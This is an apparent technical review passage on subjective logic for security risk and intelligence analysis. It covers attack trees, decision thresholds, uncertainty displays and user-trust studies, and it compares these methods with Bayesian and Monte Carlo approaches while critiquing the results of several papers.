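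Roothaert compares ordinary probabilities, probability intervals and the belief functions of Dempster–Shafer theory as ways to fill the gap. The worked example comes from a podcast that the Dutch intelligence service co-produced. A chemistry teacher reports that a student keeps asking about substances that could go into an explosive. The hypotheses are direct cause for concern, possible cause for concern later, and not enough reason for concern. Roothaert assigns a belief of 0.4 to "later", 0.3 to "direct or later" and 0.1 to "not enough reason", and leaves 0.2 unassigned.

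Roothaert notes that belief functions are hard to turn into decisions. Subjective logic offers a direct way to do this through base rates. With equal base rates, the projected probabilities in the example are 0.62 for "later", 0.22 for "direct" and 0.17 for "not enough reason". The unassigned 0.2 is the uncertainty mass. The 0.3 is vague belief, which better evidence about the student's intentions could divide between "later" and "direct".

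Belief functions can also be difficult to store because they can assign belief to any combination of hypotheses. Three hypotheses may need 7 values and ten may need 1,023. An opinion that assigns belief only to single hypotheses needs one value for each, plus the uncertainty and the base rates, but it can't represent a vague judgement like the 0.3.

Roothaert also points out that most uncertainty in this field is not stable over time. People and organisations change their behaviour, so past frequencies may not describe the present. This problem affects base rates and track records in subjective logic as much as ordinary probabilities. The planned extension of TIDO would also record how reliable each source is and discount its evidence accordingly. The work is part of an unfinished doctorate, and Roothaert has not yet chosen a method.

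### What an attacker could achieve

An attack tree, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier introduced in 1999, puts an attacker's goal at the top and branches down into the steps that could achieve it. At an "and" branch all the steps must succeed, and at an "or" branch one is enough. Analysts usually give each basic step a probability and calculate upwards to the goal. *Modelling Security Risk Scenarios Using Subjective Attack Trees* (Al-Hadhrami, Collinson and Oren, 2021) replaces the probabilities with subjective-logic opinions, because analysts often lack the data for precise figures.

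For two independent steps that must both succeed, subjective logic gives

b = b₁b₂ + [(1 − a₁)a₂b₁u₂ + a₁(1 − a₂)u₁b₂] / (1 − a₁a₂)

d = d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂

a = a₁a₂

and u is what remains. The projected probability of the result is the product of the two projected probabilities, as in ordinary probability.

Suppose an intruder on the server could reach the customer database only by getting past a second control. The analyst knows nothing about that control, so she gives this step a vacuous opinion with a base rate of 0.5. Combining it with the server's opinion of (0.689, 0.069, 0.242) gives (0.33, 0.07, 0.60) and a projected probability of 0.36. The belief of 0.33 is odd, since there is no evidence about the second control. The rule creates it from the base rate so that the projected probability equals the product of the two opinions' projected probabilities.

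Al-Hadhrami and colleagues tested their trees on the installation of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. The installation involves five basic steps. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.86, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 for the steps, an ordinary attack tree gave a likelihood of 0.605. They then replaced the probabilities with increasingly uncertain opinions. When every opinion was vacuous, the likelihood fell to 0.156.

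The likelihood fell because the inputs changed, not because of the uncertainty calculation. A vacuous opinion with a base rate of 0.5 projects to 0.5, and an ordinary attack tree with 0.5 for every step also gives 0.156. Replacing the analyst's opinions with vacuous ones moves the probability of every step to its base rate. This lowers the likelihood of the attack if the analyst had put all the steps above 0.5, as here, and can raise it if some were well below 0.5, even though nothing new has been learned about the attacker.

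In another experiment, Al-Hadhrami and colleagues swapped the "and" and "or" branches and found a case where the ordinary tree would lead a manager to leave the system unprotected, but the subjective tree would lead the manager to protect it. They take this to show that modelling uncertainty matters. However, they report that the likelihood for the original tree rises by 0.159 at full uncertainty, which is impossible because it can't rise above 0.156.

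Al-Hadhrami and colleagues also propose a way to derive the opinion on each step from how easy the vulnerability is to exploit and how difficult the attack is. The analyst divides belief among three levels of vulnerability and four of difficulty. Three rules together cover all twelve combinations and give likelihoods of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. They calculate an opinion from each rule and keep the one with the highest projected probability. But the rules describe separate cases, so their contributions should be added. For the first step in their example, keeping only the largest gives 0.65, while the sum is 0.73.

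*Security Analysis Using Subjective Attack Trees*, a companion paper by Al-Hadhrami, Collinson and Oren, adds the cost and effect of countermeasures. A countermeasure that is 30 per cent effective reduces the belief and base rate of an attack step by 30 per cent, adds the lost belief to disbelief and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. Risk is the likelihood multiplied by the impact, which runs from 0 to 1, and the result is a Beta distribution. A cautious manager can plan for the top of the distribution's range, and one with a small budget can plan for the middle or the bottom.

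The paper's example is an attack that overloads a service. The opinion that the attack will succeed is (0.75, 0.03, 0.22), with a base rate of 0.89, and the impact is 0.952. The paper reports a mean risk of 0.90 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.83 to 0.97. However, the middle 95 per cent of its stated distribution, which has parameters of 8.19 and 1, runs from 0.64 to nearly 1. The interval given to the manager is less than half as wide as it should be, which defeats the purpose of carrying the uncertainty through the calculation.

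Al-Hadhrami and colleagues then estimate the return on four countermeasures. Two are worth buying, with returns of 0.70 and 0.01, and the other two lose money. The calculation subtracts a cost in dollars from a risk on a scale of 0 to 100, so it assumes that one point of risk is worth one dollar. If a point were worth slightly less, the countermeasure with a return of 0.01 would also lose money. The researchers report that their approach seems more likely to favor protecting systems when there is uncertainty. That tendency probably depends on the shape of the tree and the base rates, since the base rate affects the results in the Stuxnet example.

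### Why a different decision is not a better one

A subjective Bayesian network can also represent consequences, such as financial loss or damage to an organisation's reputation, and events that reduce them. In *A Subjective Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, Al-Hadhrami used one to choose between taking no action against wiper malware, which destroys data, and making a particular response. Taking no action had the better risk index, at 0.248 compared with 0.397 for the response (lower is better).

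Al-Hadhrami then generated three sets of ordinary probabilities from the opinions, treated them as the true values, and calculated the same risks with an ordinary Bayesian network.

| Method | Risk with r0 | Risk with r1 | Preferred rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective network | 0.248 | 0.397 | r0 |
| Probabilities, run 1 | 0.185 | 0.175 | r1 |
| Probabilities, run 2 | 0.116 | 0.105 | r1 |
| Probabilities, run 3 | 0.137 | 0.144 | r0 |

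Two of the three runs favoured the response. Al-Hadhrami concludes that taking uncertainty into account may lead to different decisions, which is true but does not show that the decisions are better. Coin tosses would also disagree with the ordinary network about half the time. Showing an improvement requires comparing the decisions with actual outcomes or a known truth, but this study derived its "truth" from the opinions under test.

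If anything, the figures are evidence against the subjective network. If the probabilities from the three runs are taken as true, r0 was the worse choice in two of them. The margins are small, though, and the average risk over the three runs is nearly equal, at 0.146 for r0 and 0.141 for r1. The subjective network gives a large difference between the rules, and both of its indices are higher than any of the six ordinary ones. Projected probabilities in a subjective network follow the ordinary formulas, so the index may include some of the uncertainty as damage. The three sets of probabilities may also have been untypical of the opinions.

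A decision that reverses because of uncertainty alone is generally suspect. If the loss is a probability multiplied by a fixed impact, the average loss depends only on the projected probability. Two opinions with the same projected probability, one nearly certain and the other nearly vacuous, then justify the same action. Uncertainty should change the choice if the team can collect more evidence before acting, or if it is willing to accept a higher average loss to avoid the worst outcomes.

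A team that wants protection against bad outcomes can also choose security controls by a rule designed for that purpose. *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support* (Zhang and Malacaria, 2025) represents threats with probabilistic attack graphs and allows for uncertainty about how well controls work. One of its two models uses minmax regret, which picks the controls whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been. The attitude to risk is then an explicit rule that a manager can inspect, whereas in the subjective attack trees part of it is contained in the base rates.

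A fairer test of the subjective network would generate thousands of sets of probabilities from the opinions, use each method to choose a rule without access to those sets, and compare the average losses. It should also include some sets that fit the opinions poorly, because real analysts' opinions are sometimes wrong.

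## Presenting uncertainty and deciding what to do

The detector and the threat feed together give a probability of 0.71 that the server is compromised, with an uncertainty mass of 0.24. The security team isolates a server when this probability exceeds 0.65, a threshold that could come from comparing two costs. Suppose that taking this server offline costs £65,000 in lost business, whether or not there is an intruder, and that leaving an intruder in place costs £100,000. Isolation is then cheaper on average when the probability of compromise exceeds 65/100.

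### When uncertainty should change the decision

The team can also inspect the server first. An inspection costs £5,000, and an intruder does another £10,000 of damage while it lasts. The team then isolates the server only if it finds somebody. In thousands of pounds, the costs are:

| Action | Server compromised | Server clean | Average at P = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate now | 65 | 65 | 65.0 |
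| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 71.3 |
| Inspect first | 80 | 5 | 58.5 |

Inspection has the lowest average loss when P is between 0.2 and 0.8. Although inspecting can remove uncertainty, the uncertainty mass does not affect this range, because only P enters the averages. An inspection that settles the question is valuable because the server may or may not be compromised, and P already measures that. If the regular contacts with an outside address raise P to 0.95, the team should isolate the server at once.

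The uncertainty mass matters when new evidence can shift P but not settle the question. Suppose nobody can inspect the server, but the team can search the logs for five more independent signs, each worth one item of evidence for or against. The present opinion is equivalent to 6.3 items. Under the matching Beta distribution, the search has a 19 per cent chance of bringing P below 0.65, and being able to change course saves about £1,600 on average. If the same P rested on 98 items, five items against compromise would lower it only to 0.68, so the search could not change the decision and would be worth nothing. Waiting for evidence to arrive has the same kind of value, minus the damage an intruder does in the meantime.

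Passing the case to a person is worthwhile if that person can find out something the software could not. A classifier's high uncertainty about an unfamiliar input is a good reason to do so. If the evidence is ample but evenly split, a person who reads the same evidence will probably do no better. With the costs above, inspecting has a lower expected cost than isolating at once unless the inspector misses more than about 37 per cent of intruders.

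Some organisations care more about the worst case than the average. An opinion gives them a range for the probability, from b to b + u. Suppose the team has only the threat feed, with its discounted opinion of (0.36, 0, 0.64), and cannot inspect. Doing nothing costs £42,000 on average, and isolating costs £65,000. A manager who plans for the top of the range, where P is 1, would isolate anyway. But the range for an unexamined server also reaches 1, so under this rule the manager would have to isolate every server that nobody had looked at. It is better to express caution by assigning a higher cost to a missed intruder. If the manager sets that cost at £200,000, the threshold falls to 0.325. The team would then isolate the server on the feed's warning but leave alone a server for which it has only the base rate of 0.1.

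### Finding which evidence to collect

In the peacekeeping scenario of Kaplan and colleagues, Route B had a 0.86 probability of being safe while the camera's classifier was undecided about the market. That probability would have been 0.92 if the market was calm and 0.26 if it was violent. Route A, at 0.90, would have been the best choice or very nearly the best in either case, so the footage had little bearing on which route to take, though it mattered for the size of the escort.

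Larger networks need a systematic way to find such gaps. Tomsett, Kaplan and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-aware Situational Understanding*, propose three methods for finding the reasoning paths in a subjective Bayesian network that lead to low confidence, so that people can collect the data that would raise it. They evaluated the methods on a case study they developed with professional intelligence analysts.

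For a small problem, an analyst can change one input at a time and recalculate. The table shows the results for the server, assuming that additional evidence from each source resembles what that source has already supplied.

| Additional evidence | Fused uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 0.242 |
| Twice as many items from the feed | 0.228 |
| Twice as many checks on the detector's reliability | 0.219 |
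| Twice as many items from the detector | 0.213 |
| A third, independent source with two items, trusted at 0.8 | 0.208 |

Two items from a new source reduce the uncertainty more than 18 further items from the detector, because discounting limits what any one source can contribute. Inspecting the server is better still, because its result would determine what to do, and the purpose of reducing uncertainty is to make that decision.

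### Tests with people

These calculations help only if people read the results correctly, and researchers have barely tested that. One study showed opinions to three people who were not intelligence analysts, and another showed six analysts a tool that does not display opinions.

In *Subjective Bayesian Networks and Human-in-the-Loop Situational Understanding*, Braines, Thomas and colleagues present a chat interface for questioning a subjective Bayesian network about the share prices of eight German companies. They first checked the network's uncertainty estimates by treating a network built from 365 days of prices as the truth and giving subjective networks only 10 or 30 days of data. With 10 days, the stated uncertainty implied a typical error of 0.101, and the actual error was 0.124. With 30 days, the figures were 0.049 and 0.047. An algorithm, standing in for an expert, had already found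 which companies' prices were linked, so the test did not cover what happens when a user adds a mistaken link, which the interface allows.

They then chose three people at Cardiff University with different knowledge of probability: an expert in probabilistic inference, a doctoral student who had worked in software, and a sociologist with little or no experience of the subject. The three read a briefing and looked at mock-ups of six commands, since no working system existed yet. For each command they rated four statements on a five-point scale, such as whether the exchange felt natural, and then nine more about the interface as a whole.

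One mock-up used words to express high confidence that Henkel's share price was very likely to change if Bayer's did. A more detailed version added the numbers 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, with a note explaining them. The three participants mostly agreed with the favourable statements and disagreed with the unfavourable ones, though answers with more text seemed to feel less natural. None of them had to make a decision, so the study can't show whether the words or the numbers helped.

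The mock-ups also show how such a display could mislead. In one, the question was what would happen if the prices of Porsche and Continental changed, but the answer included an opinion of (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) that Porsche's would change, which the question had already assumed. Another line described (0.1, 0.05, 0.85) as low confidence that Volkswagen's price was "somewhat likely" to change. That opinion is equivalent to about a third of one observation, so a reader who remembers only "somewhat likely" would expect a change that the evidence hardly supports.

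The second study, reported in *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022), concerned CISpaces, the argument-building tool. Six expert analysts from Britain and the United States watched a ten-minute video demonstration based on an invented scenario, then answered 35 multiple-choice and 17 open questions. They did not use the tool themselves.

Most of the median answers were favourable. The analysts thought CISpaces would make analysis more robust and help colleagues follow each other's reasoning, and several thought it suited long-term work or training. Their main worry was time, and one expected building the diagrams to make the work take ten times as long. They all valued the feature that traces information back to its origin. One explained that analysts can mistake one piece of information reported in several ways for several pieces. This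 error makes cumulative fusion overconfident.

Toniolo and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of what would lead analysts to adopt the tool. They expected seven positive links between factors, but four were negative. Ease of use, for instance, appeared to make the tool seem less useful. They attribute this to the small sample and treat the model as tentative. They conclude that the tool's methods may improve performance, but the study measured only first impressions. Dhami and colleagues had found that training in a structured technique could change how analysts worked without making them more accurate.

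CISpaces marks each claim as accepted, rejected or undecided, and shows which combinations of claims can be accepted together. It also calculates something close to an opinion when it gathers reports from the public. In one example, ten residents describe the colour of their tap water, and six say clear, two yellow, one brown and one white. The tool gives "clear" an expected probability of 0.54, which is the projected probability of an opinion with W = 2, equal base rates and an uncertainty of 0.17. But only the most common answer, "clear", enters the analyst's diagram as a claim. The diagram omits the uncertainty and the three reports of yellow or brown water.

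### A simulation of alert displays

Security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that handle an organisation's security alerts, often see a confidence score beside each alert. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) compared three ways of presenting this score. For each one, they assumed a fixed rule for when an analyst would escalate an alert and applied it to a public dataset of network traffic, without involving any analysts. They used two detection models, logistic regression and a random forest, and weighted a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm.

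| Display | Simulated analyst escalates at | Missed, logistic regression | Cost, logistic regression | Missed, random forest | Cost, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label only | 0.5 | 23,693 | 249,889 | 27,400 | 286,034 |
| Raw confidence | 0.7 | 32,490 | 334,185 | 27,509 | 282,771 |
| Calibrated confidence with advice | 0.09 | 2,286 | 43,256 | 77 | 18,777 |

The threshold of 0.09 is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs, or 1/11. The server's threshold follows the same formula. A needless isolation costs 65, and missing an intruder costs 35 more than isolating, so the threshold is 65/(65 + 35), or 0.65.

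Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that the third display greatly reduces losses. Their results support the narrower point that a threshold chosen to suit the costs does better than one that ignores them. The improvement comes from assuming that analysts follow the advice perfectly. Chowdhury and Tanvir expected the raw scores to do harm, but the scores slightly reduced the total cost for the random forest.

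The display's uncertainty cue did not change any decisions. It marks an alert as highly uncertain if its calibrated probability is between 0.45 and 0.55, and the rule then escalates the alert as a precaution, but every such alert is already far above the 0.09 threshold. The cue measures how close the probability is to 0.5, not uncertainty mass, so it would treat a vacuous opinion with a base rate of 0.1 as having low uncertainty. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners but left it for future work.

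### A user's trust as an opinion

A warning is useful only if it changes how much people rely on a system. The *CRiDiT* testbed is meant to measure that reliance. It represents a user's trust in an AI system as an opinion, based mainly on whether the user accepts or rejects the system's answers. It then compares the opinion's projected probability with a separate score for the system's trustworthiness, and reports over-trust if the probability exceeds the score by more than a set margin, between 0.06 and 0.08.

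Fifteen people used a chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, over 144 recorded steps. Without telling them, an experimenter inserted flaws and corrections into the exchanges. After 16 of the 25 events that lowered the system's score, the user's trust did not change. A standard warning to check the output, shown alone, left trust unchanged in 21 of 26 cases of over-trust. When the experimenter also prompted the chatbot to respond to the problem, trust changed in 19 of 21 cases, but it rose in 14 and fell in 5.

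These results are more informative about the testbed than about its users. All 15 sessions began with a reading of under-trust, because the system's starting score was 0.925, taken from a general benchmark, while the users' starting scores averaged 0.658. The testbed would have signalled a need for action at 103 of the 144 steps. Corrections reduced over-trust in all six cases, partly because the testbed counts a correction as evidence in the system's favour. The experimenter also decided when to intervene and how to score the system.

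The testbed reduces each opinion to one number before comparing it, which discards the uncertainty. The researchers conclude that the next version should compare the underlying evidence.

### Wording the report

A report should state likelihood and confidence in separate sentences and then explain the confidence. For the server, an analyst might write:

> It is likely (about 70 per cent) that an intruder controls this server. Our confidence is moderate because the judgement rests mainly on one detector, we have checked only eight of its recent verdicts, and nobody has inspected the server. We recommend inspecting the server before isolating it, which would cost about £5,000.

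Giving the number prevents readers from attaching their own meaning to "likely". The "moderate" rating should also reflect doubts that the uncertainty mass leaves out. If the analyst had used a base rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, P would be 0.81 and isolating at once would be slightly cheaper than inspecting. Readers should know that the recommendation depends on the choice of base rate.

Explaining the confidence also helps the reader decide what to do next:

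| Source of the uncertainty | Possible wording | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Few observations | "The feed has sent only three reports." | Collect more evidence |
| Conflicting sources | "The detector indicates an intruder, but the administrator found none." | Find out which is wrong |
| Doubt about a source | "We have checked only eight of the detector's verdicts." | Check more of them |
| Unfamiliar input | "The classifier had no similar cases in its training data." | Have a person look |

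General cautions attached to every output had little effect in the CRiDiT sessions, so a specific explanation is probably more useful. It should also be easy to see. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) compared two designs for showing uncertain information with a small sample, and users were most aware of the situation when they could read the labels without hovering. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (2025), most participants understood the basics of an ordinary Bayesian network, and verbal explanations of how evidence changed the probabilities improved their understanding. The explanations also increased their trust, which helps only when the network is right.

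When uncertainty is very high, the analyst should avoid words that suggest a claim is likely or unlikely. The scale that Braines and colleagues adapted from Jøsang's book has nine likelihood terms at total confidence, three at low confidence and only "chances about even" at no confidence. That term suits a base rate of 0.5, but for an unexamined server it would be clearer to write that about one in ten similar servers is compromised and that there is no specific evidence about this one.

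A decision-maker rarely needs the four numbers of the opinion, but another analyst does. The working file should contain b, d, u and a, the value of W, and a list of the sources with their separate opinions. A colleague who receives only "likely, moderate confidence" cannot tell how much evidence the judgment is based on, or whether it already includes the threat feed they are about to add.

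## How subjective logic compares with probabilistic methods

Ordinary probability gives each proposition a single number. Subjective logic also records the amount of evidence behind that number. A full Bayesian treatment gives each unknown probability a distribution, such as a Beta or a Dirichlet, and computes the exact distribution of any conclusion. Subjective logic partly restates this calculation in another notation and partly approximates it.

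When an analyst combines opinions with "and", "or" or deduction, the projected probability follows the ordinary rules of probability. Subjective logic's second layer, the stated uncertainty, therefore does not improve the best guess. Any gain has to come from the uncertainty, so a comparison must check whether it is right.

### Fusion as Beta updating

A Bayesian begins the server problem with a Beta distribution for the probability of compromise. With a base rate of 0.1 and W = 2, its parameters are 0.2 and 1.8. Each item of evidence for compromise adds 1 to the first parameter, and each item against adds 1 to the second.

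| Step | Items for | Items against | Beta parameters | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0 | 0 | 0.20, 1.80 | 0.100 |
| Add the discounted detector | 4.57 | 0.57 | 4.77, 2.37 | 0.668 |
| Add the discounted feed | 1.13 | 0 | 5.90, 2.37 | 0.713 |

Cumulative fusion gave the opinion (0.689, 0.069, 0.242), which converts to the same two parameters, 5.90 and 2.37. The two methods match exactly for any amounts of evidence because both add up the items. A statistician would reach the same mean, and the same standard deviation of 0.149, without using subjective logic.

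The two methods therefore make the same assumptions, treating the items as independent observations of the same kind. Dezert and colleagues object that the fusion formula lacks a product of the two beliefs, but this objection applies equally to Beta updating.

Averaging fusion has a looser Bayesian counterpart. For two sources, it amounts to counting each observation as half an observation, a rule of thumb for handling shared evidence. A Bayesian would instead try to model which observations the sources share.

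### What discounting leaves out

The equivalence with Beta updating holds only after the analyst has discounted the sources, because discounting is not itself a Beta update. If a trust of 0.8 in the detector means an 80 per cent chance that its evidence is sound and a 20 per cent chance that it is worthless, the exact result is a mixture of two distributions, with 80 per cent of the weight on a Beta with parameters 16.2 and 3.8 and 20 per cent on the starting Beta.

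The mean of this mixture is 0.668, the same as the discounted opinion's projected probability, but its standard deviation is 0.30, compared with 0.17 for the discounted opinion. The mixture has one peak near 0.8 and another near zero. No opinion can represent it, because matching its mean and standard deviation with W = 2 would require an uncertainty mass above 1.

Carrying the same reasoning through both sources means considering four cases, in which both, only one or neither is reliable.

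| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount each source, then fuse | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Mixture over the four cases | 0.74 | 0.23 |

The mixture includes an 8 per cent chance that both sources are worthless, in which case the server's probability would return to its base rate. Subjective logic smooths that possibility into a single-peaked distribution. The recommendation stays the same, since inspecting the server has the lowest expected loss at either mean, but subjective logic's error bar is about a third too narrow. The mixture is also simplified, because a fuller model would revise the chance that each source is reliable based on how far the two agree.

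### Monte Carlo tests of the "and" operator

Subjective logic also approximates products of probabilities. If two unknown probabilities each have a Beta distribution, their product generally does not, so an operator that returns an opinion must approximate it with a Beta distribution. In 2005, Jøsang and McAnally compared the "and" operator with the exact answer in a single case. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Approximation of Subjective Logic Operators* (2018) measures the approximation error more widely using Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a distribution by drawing many random values from it.

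The researchers picked two opinions at random and multiplied them with the "and" operator. They then drew as many as 100,000 pairs of probabilities from the two matching Beta distributions, multiplied each pair, and smoothed the results into a curve close to the true distribution. They measured how much the operator's distribution overlapped with this curve and repeated the exercise 100 times. For comparison, they fitted a Beta distribution and a bell curve, both with the correct mean and variance.

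| Approximation to the product | Typical overlap with the true distribution |
|---|---|
| Beta with the correct mean and variance | about 95% |
| Subjective-logic "and" operator | about 90% |
| Bell curve with the correct mean and variance | about 83% |

The operator gets the mean right but not the variance. The fitted Beta gets both right and costs no more to calculate, because the variance of a product of independent quantities has a simple formula:

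Var(XY) = E(X)²·Var(Y) + E(Y)²·Var(X) + Var(X)·Var(Y)

This removes much of the computational argument for the standard operator, because an analyst can calculate the mean and variance in a spreadsheet and convert the resulting Beta distribution back into an opinion.

The study re-examined the case that Jøsang and McAnally took to be the worst, two vacuous opinions with base rates of 0.5. The operator's distribution overlapped with the true one by about 90 per cent, and the fitted Beta's by about 98 per cent. But 90 per cent is also the operator's typical result, and its results varied a lot between pairs of opinions, so this case does not set a limit on the error. The errors grew slightly as the researchers multiplied three, four and five opinions.

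In practice the loss can be small. For an intruder who must control the server and also get past a second control about which nothing is known, the "and" operator gave a projected probability of 0.36. The matching Beta distribution has a standard deviation of 0.231, compared with the exact value of 0.223.

In the study's similar test of "fusion", subjective logic did about as well as the fitted Beta. But the operation tested multiplies the two probabilities and rescales the result, so it is not cumulative fusion. The researchers also built the subjective-logic version by matching the mean and variance in the first place.

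### How to tell whether stated uncertainty is right

To evaluate a longer chain of reasoning, researchers need to test its final answer. They usually draw the true probabilities at random, then generate a small number of observations from them. Each method receives only the observations and returns a projected probability and a distribution around it, which the researchers compare with the truth. Al-Hadhrami's study of security risk instead derived its "truth" from the opinions under test.

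Researchers compare a method's actual error with its stated error. The actual error is the root-mean-square distance between the projected probability and the true one, and the stated error is the typical distance that the method's own distributions imply. A method is overconfident if its stated error is smaller than its actual error. Researchers also check coverage, which is how often the true probability falls inside the method's ranges. An 80 per cent range should contain it 80 per cent of the time.

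These tests assume honest, relevant observations, so they check the arithmetic but not the analyst's judgement about matters such as whether 16 past alarms are good evidence about the present one.

### Standard operators in logic programs

A probabilistic logic program consists of facts with probabilities and rules that connect them. In a standard example, an alarm goes off if there is a burglary or an earthquake, and John telephones if the alarm goes off and he hears it. The program can compute the probability of a burglary, given that John has telephoned, by adding and multiplying probabilities and then dividing the probability of "burglary and call" by the probability of "call".

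*Probabilistic Logic Programming with Beta-Distributed Random Variables* (Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) replaces the probabilities in probabilistic logic programs with opinions and compares two ways of computing with them. One uses the sum, product and division operators from Jøsang's book. The other computes the mean and variance of each result and fits a Beta distribution to them, assuming at every step that the quantities are independent.

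One test program modelled four people who may smoke because of stress or the influence of a friend who smokes. The researchers drew 100 sets of true probabilities and generated ten sets of observations from each. With ten observations of each variable, the book's operators underestimated their error, which was 0.151 against a predicted 0.118. The fitted Betas were more accurate but overestimated their error, which was 0.101 against a predicted 0.173.

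The 2018 paper says that the standard operators overestimate their error, but its figures show that they underestimate it. The reported errors also mostly rise between 50 and 100 observations, probably because rows were swapped. When the same four researchers later reran the tests with a corrected division formula, the errors fell as the amount of data increased.

That later work, *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), includes more competing methods and a new one that tracks which quantities depend on each other. The table gives the paper's results for a tree-shaped Bayesian network of nine yes/no variables.

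| Method | 10 observations: actual error | Stated error | 100 observations: actual error | Stated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, tracking dependence | 0.151 | 0.147 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| Subjective Bayesian network | 0.151 | 0.147 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| Monte Carlo, 100 samples | 0.152 | 0.147 | 0.055 | 0.056 |
| Fitted Betas, assuming independence | 0.151 | 0.186 | 0.054 | 0.097 |
| Standard subjective-logic operators | 0.208 | 0.156 | 0.084 | 0.059 |
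| Belief functions | 0.154 | 0.087 | 0.060 | 0.026 |
| Probability intervals | 0.163 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.077 |

The standard operators did worst on actual error, which is surprising because they preserve projected probabilities exactly. The likely cause is Jøsang's division operator, which is defined only when the two opinions meet certain conditions. Where it was undefined, the program returned a vacuous opinion with a base rate of 0.5, which replaces the answer with an even chance and raises the actual error. An analyst should therefore not build a conditional probability by dividing opinions.

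Subjective Bayesian networks, which also work with opinions, tied with the best methods on this network. They never divide two opinions with the standard operator, so the results count against one set of operators, not against recording evidence as opinions.

### Keeping track of dependence

Errors in the spread come mostly from treating related quantities as independent. Suppose an intruder who controls the server would go on to the customer database with a probability of 0.4 or to the mail system with a probability of 0.3, but never to both. The chance of either is 0.713 × 0.7, or 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10. An analyst who calculates the two branches separately and adds them as if they were independent also gets 0.50, but with a standard deviation of 0.07. That is too low because both branches depend on the same uncertain figure for the server, so if one is too high, the other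 is too.

Division errs in the opposite direction, overstating the uncertainty. In the burglary example, suppose the probabilities are 0.1 for a burglary, 0.2 for an earthquake and 0.7 for John hearing the alarm, each with its own Beta distribution. The probability of "burglary and call" is 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.07, and the probability of "call" is 0.28 × 0.7, or 0.196. The probability of a burglary given a call is therefore 0.07/0.196, or 0.36. The 0.7 appears in both and cancels out, so uncertainty about it should not affect the result. Dividing the two as if they were independent counts that uncertainty twice and gives a standard deviation of about 0.31, when the correct figure is a little over 0.2.

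The method that Cerutti and colleagues proposed in 2021 avoids both mistakes. It first turns the program into a circuit, a diagram of additions and multiplications with the basic facts at the bottom. A second, partial copy of the circuit calculates "query and evidence" alongside "evidence", so that one pass produces both numbers for the final division. Moving up the circuit, the method records the mean of every quantity and a table of covariances, which measure how errors in one quantity vary with errors in another. At an addition, it sums the variances and covariances. At a multiplication and at the final division, it uses a linear approximation. It fits a Beta distribution only at the end, to the answer.

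In the tests, the ranges from this method, Monte Carlo simulation and subjective Bayesian networks contained the true value about as often as their stated confidence levels implied, while those from the standard operators were overconfident. The new method also works on circuits with several paths between two variables, which the 2018 version of subjective belief propagation could not handle.

Its main drawback is memory use, because a full table of covariances grows with the square of the circuit's size. The researchers point out that a program can discard entries once it no longer needs them. The learning step also needs complete records, with a value for every variable, which security teams rarely have.

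The method can accept facts with correlated uncertainties if the analyst supplies the covariances. This would suit a detector and a feed that partly rely on the same traffic log, although the covariance would be difficult to estimate.

### Sampling instead of approximating

*Inference and Learning with Model Uncertainty in Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Verreet, Derkinderen and colleagues, 2022) criticises approximate operators because the order of the operations can change the result, so two circuits that encode the same program may give different answers. The fitted distribution can also have the wrong shape. In the paper's example, a claim is true if exactly one of two propositions is true, and there is almost no evidence about either. The exact distribution has a sharp peak at one half, but the fitted Beta is a low dome.

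The objection about order matters in practice because a team's confidence should not change when it rewrites its rules in an equivalent form. The objection about shape matters less for the server, where the decision depends on the mean, but it does affect anyone who reads a range or a tail probability from the Beta distribution.

Their alternative, a language called BetaProbLog, draws a random value for each uncertain fact and runs the whole circuit with those values. Repeating this many times gives a sample of answers, from which the program can calculate a mean, a spread or the chance that the probability lies below some threshold. A fact that appears in several places has the same value throughout each run, so shared facts cause no error. BetaProbLog draws the values of different facts independently, so correlated evidence still needs separate treatment.

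The team compared BetaProbLog with the 2018 method that fits Betas, which they call SLProbLog. Despite its name, SLProbLog is not the standard set of subjective-logic operators, so the comparison does not directly test those operators. On one nine-variable network with 100 data points, BetaProbLog with 1,000 samples had an actual error of 0.048, and SLProbLog had an actual error of 0.057. BetaProbLog underestimated its error at 0.035, and SLProbLog overestimated its error at 0.078. With ten data points, BetaProbLog's actual error was 0.144 and its estimated error was 0.103, while SLProbLog's were 0.152 and 0.186.

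BetaProbLog was much faster. The times below are in seconds, and "evaluate" is the time to answer once the program has built its circuit.

| Network | Variables | Parameters | BetaProbLog: build | BetaProbLog: evaluate, 10,000 samples | 2018 method: evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9 | 17 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.70 |
| A3 | 9 | 21 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 1.03 |
| Child | 20 | 230 | 0.20 | 0.02 | not supported |
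| Hepar2 | 70 | 1,453 | 1.44 | 0.12 | not supported |
| Water | 32 | 10,083 | 9.95 | 0.80 | not supported |

BetaProbLog ran its samples in parallel on a graphics processor, so part of the speed gain comes from hardware. The 2018 method has no times for the larger networks because it can't handle variables with more than two values. Cerutti and colleagues had found Monte Carlo simulation with 100 samples substantially slower than their own covariance method, and the simulation needed more than 200 samples to estimate the spread equally well. Across both studies, the speed ranking depends more on the implementation than on the mathematics.

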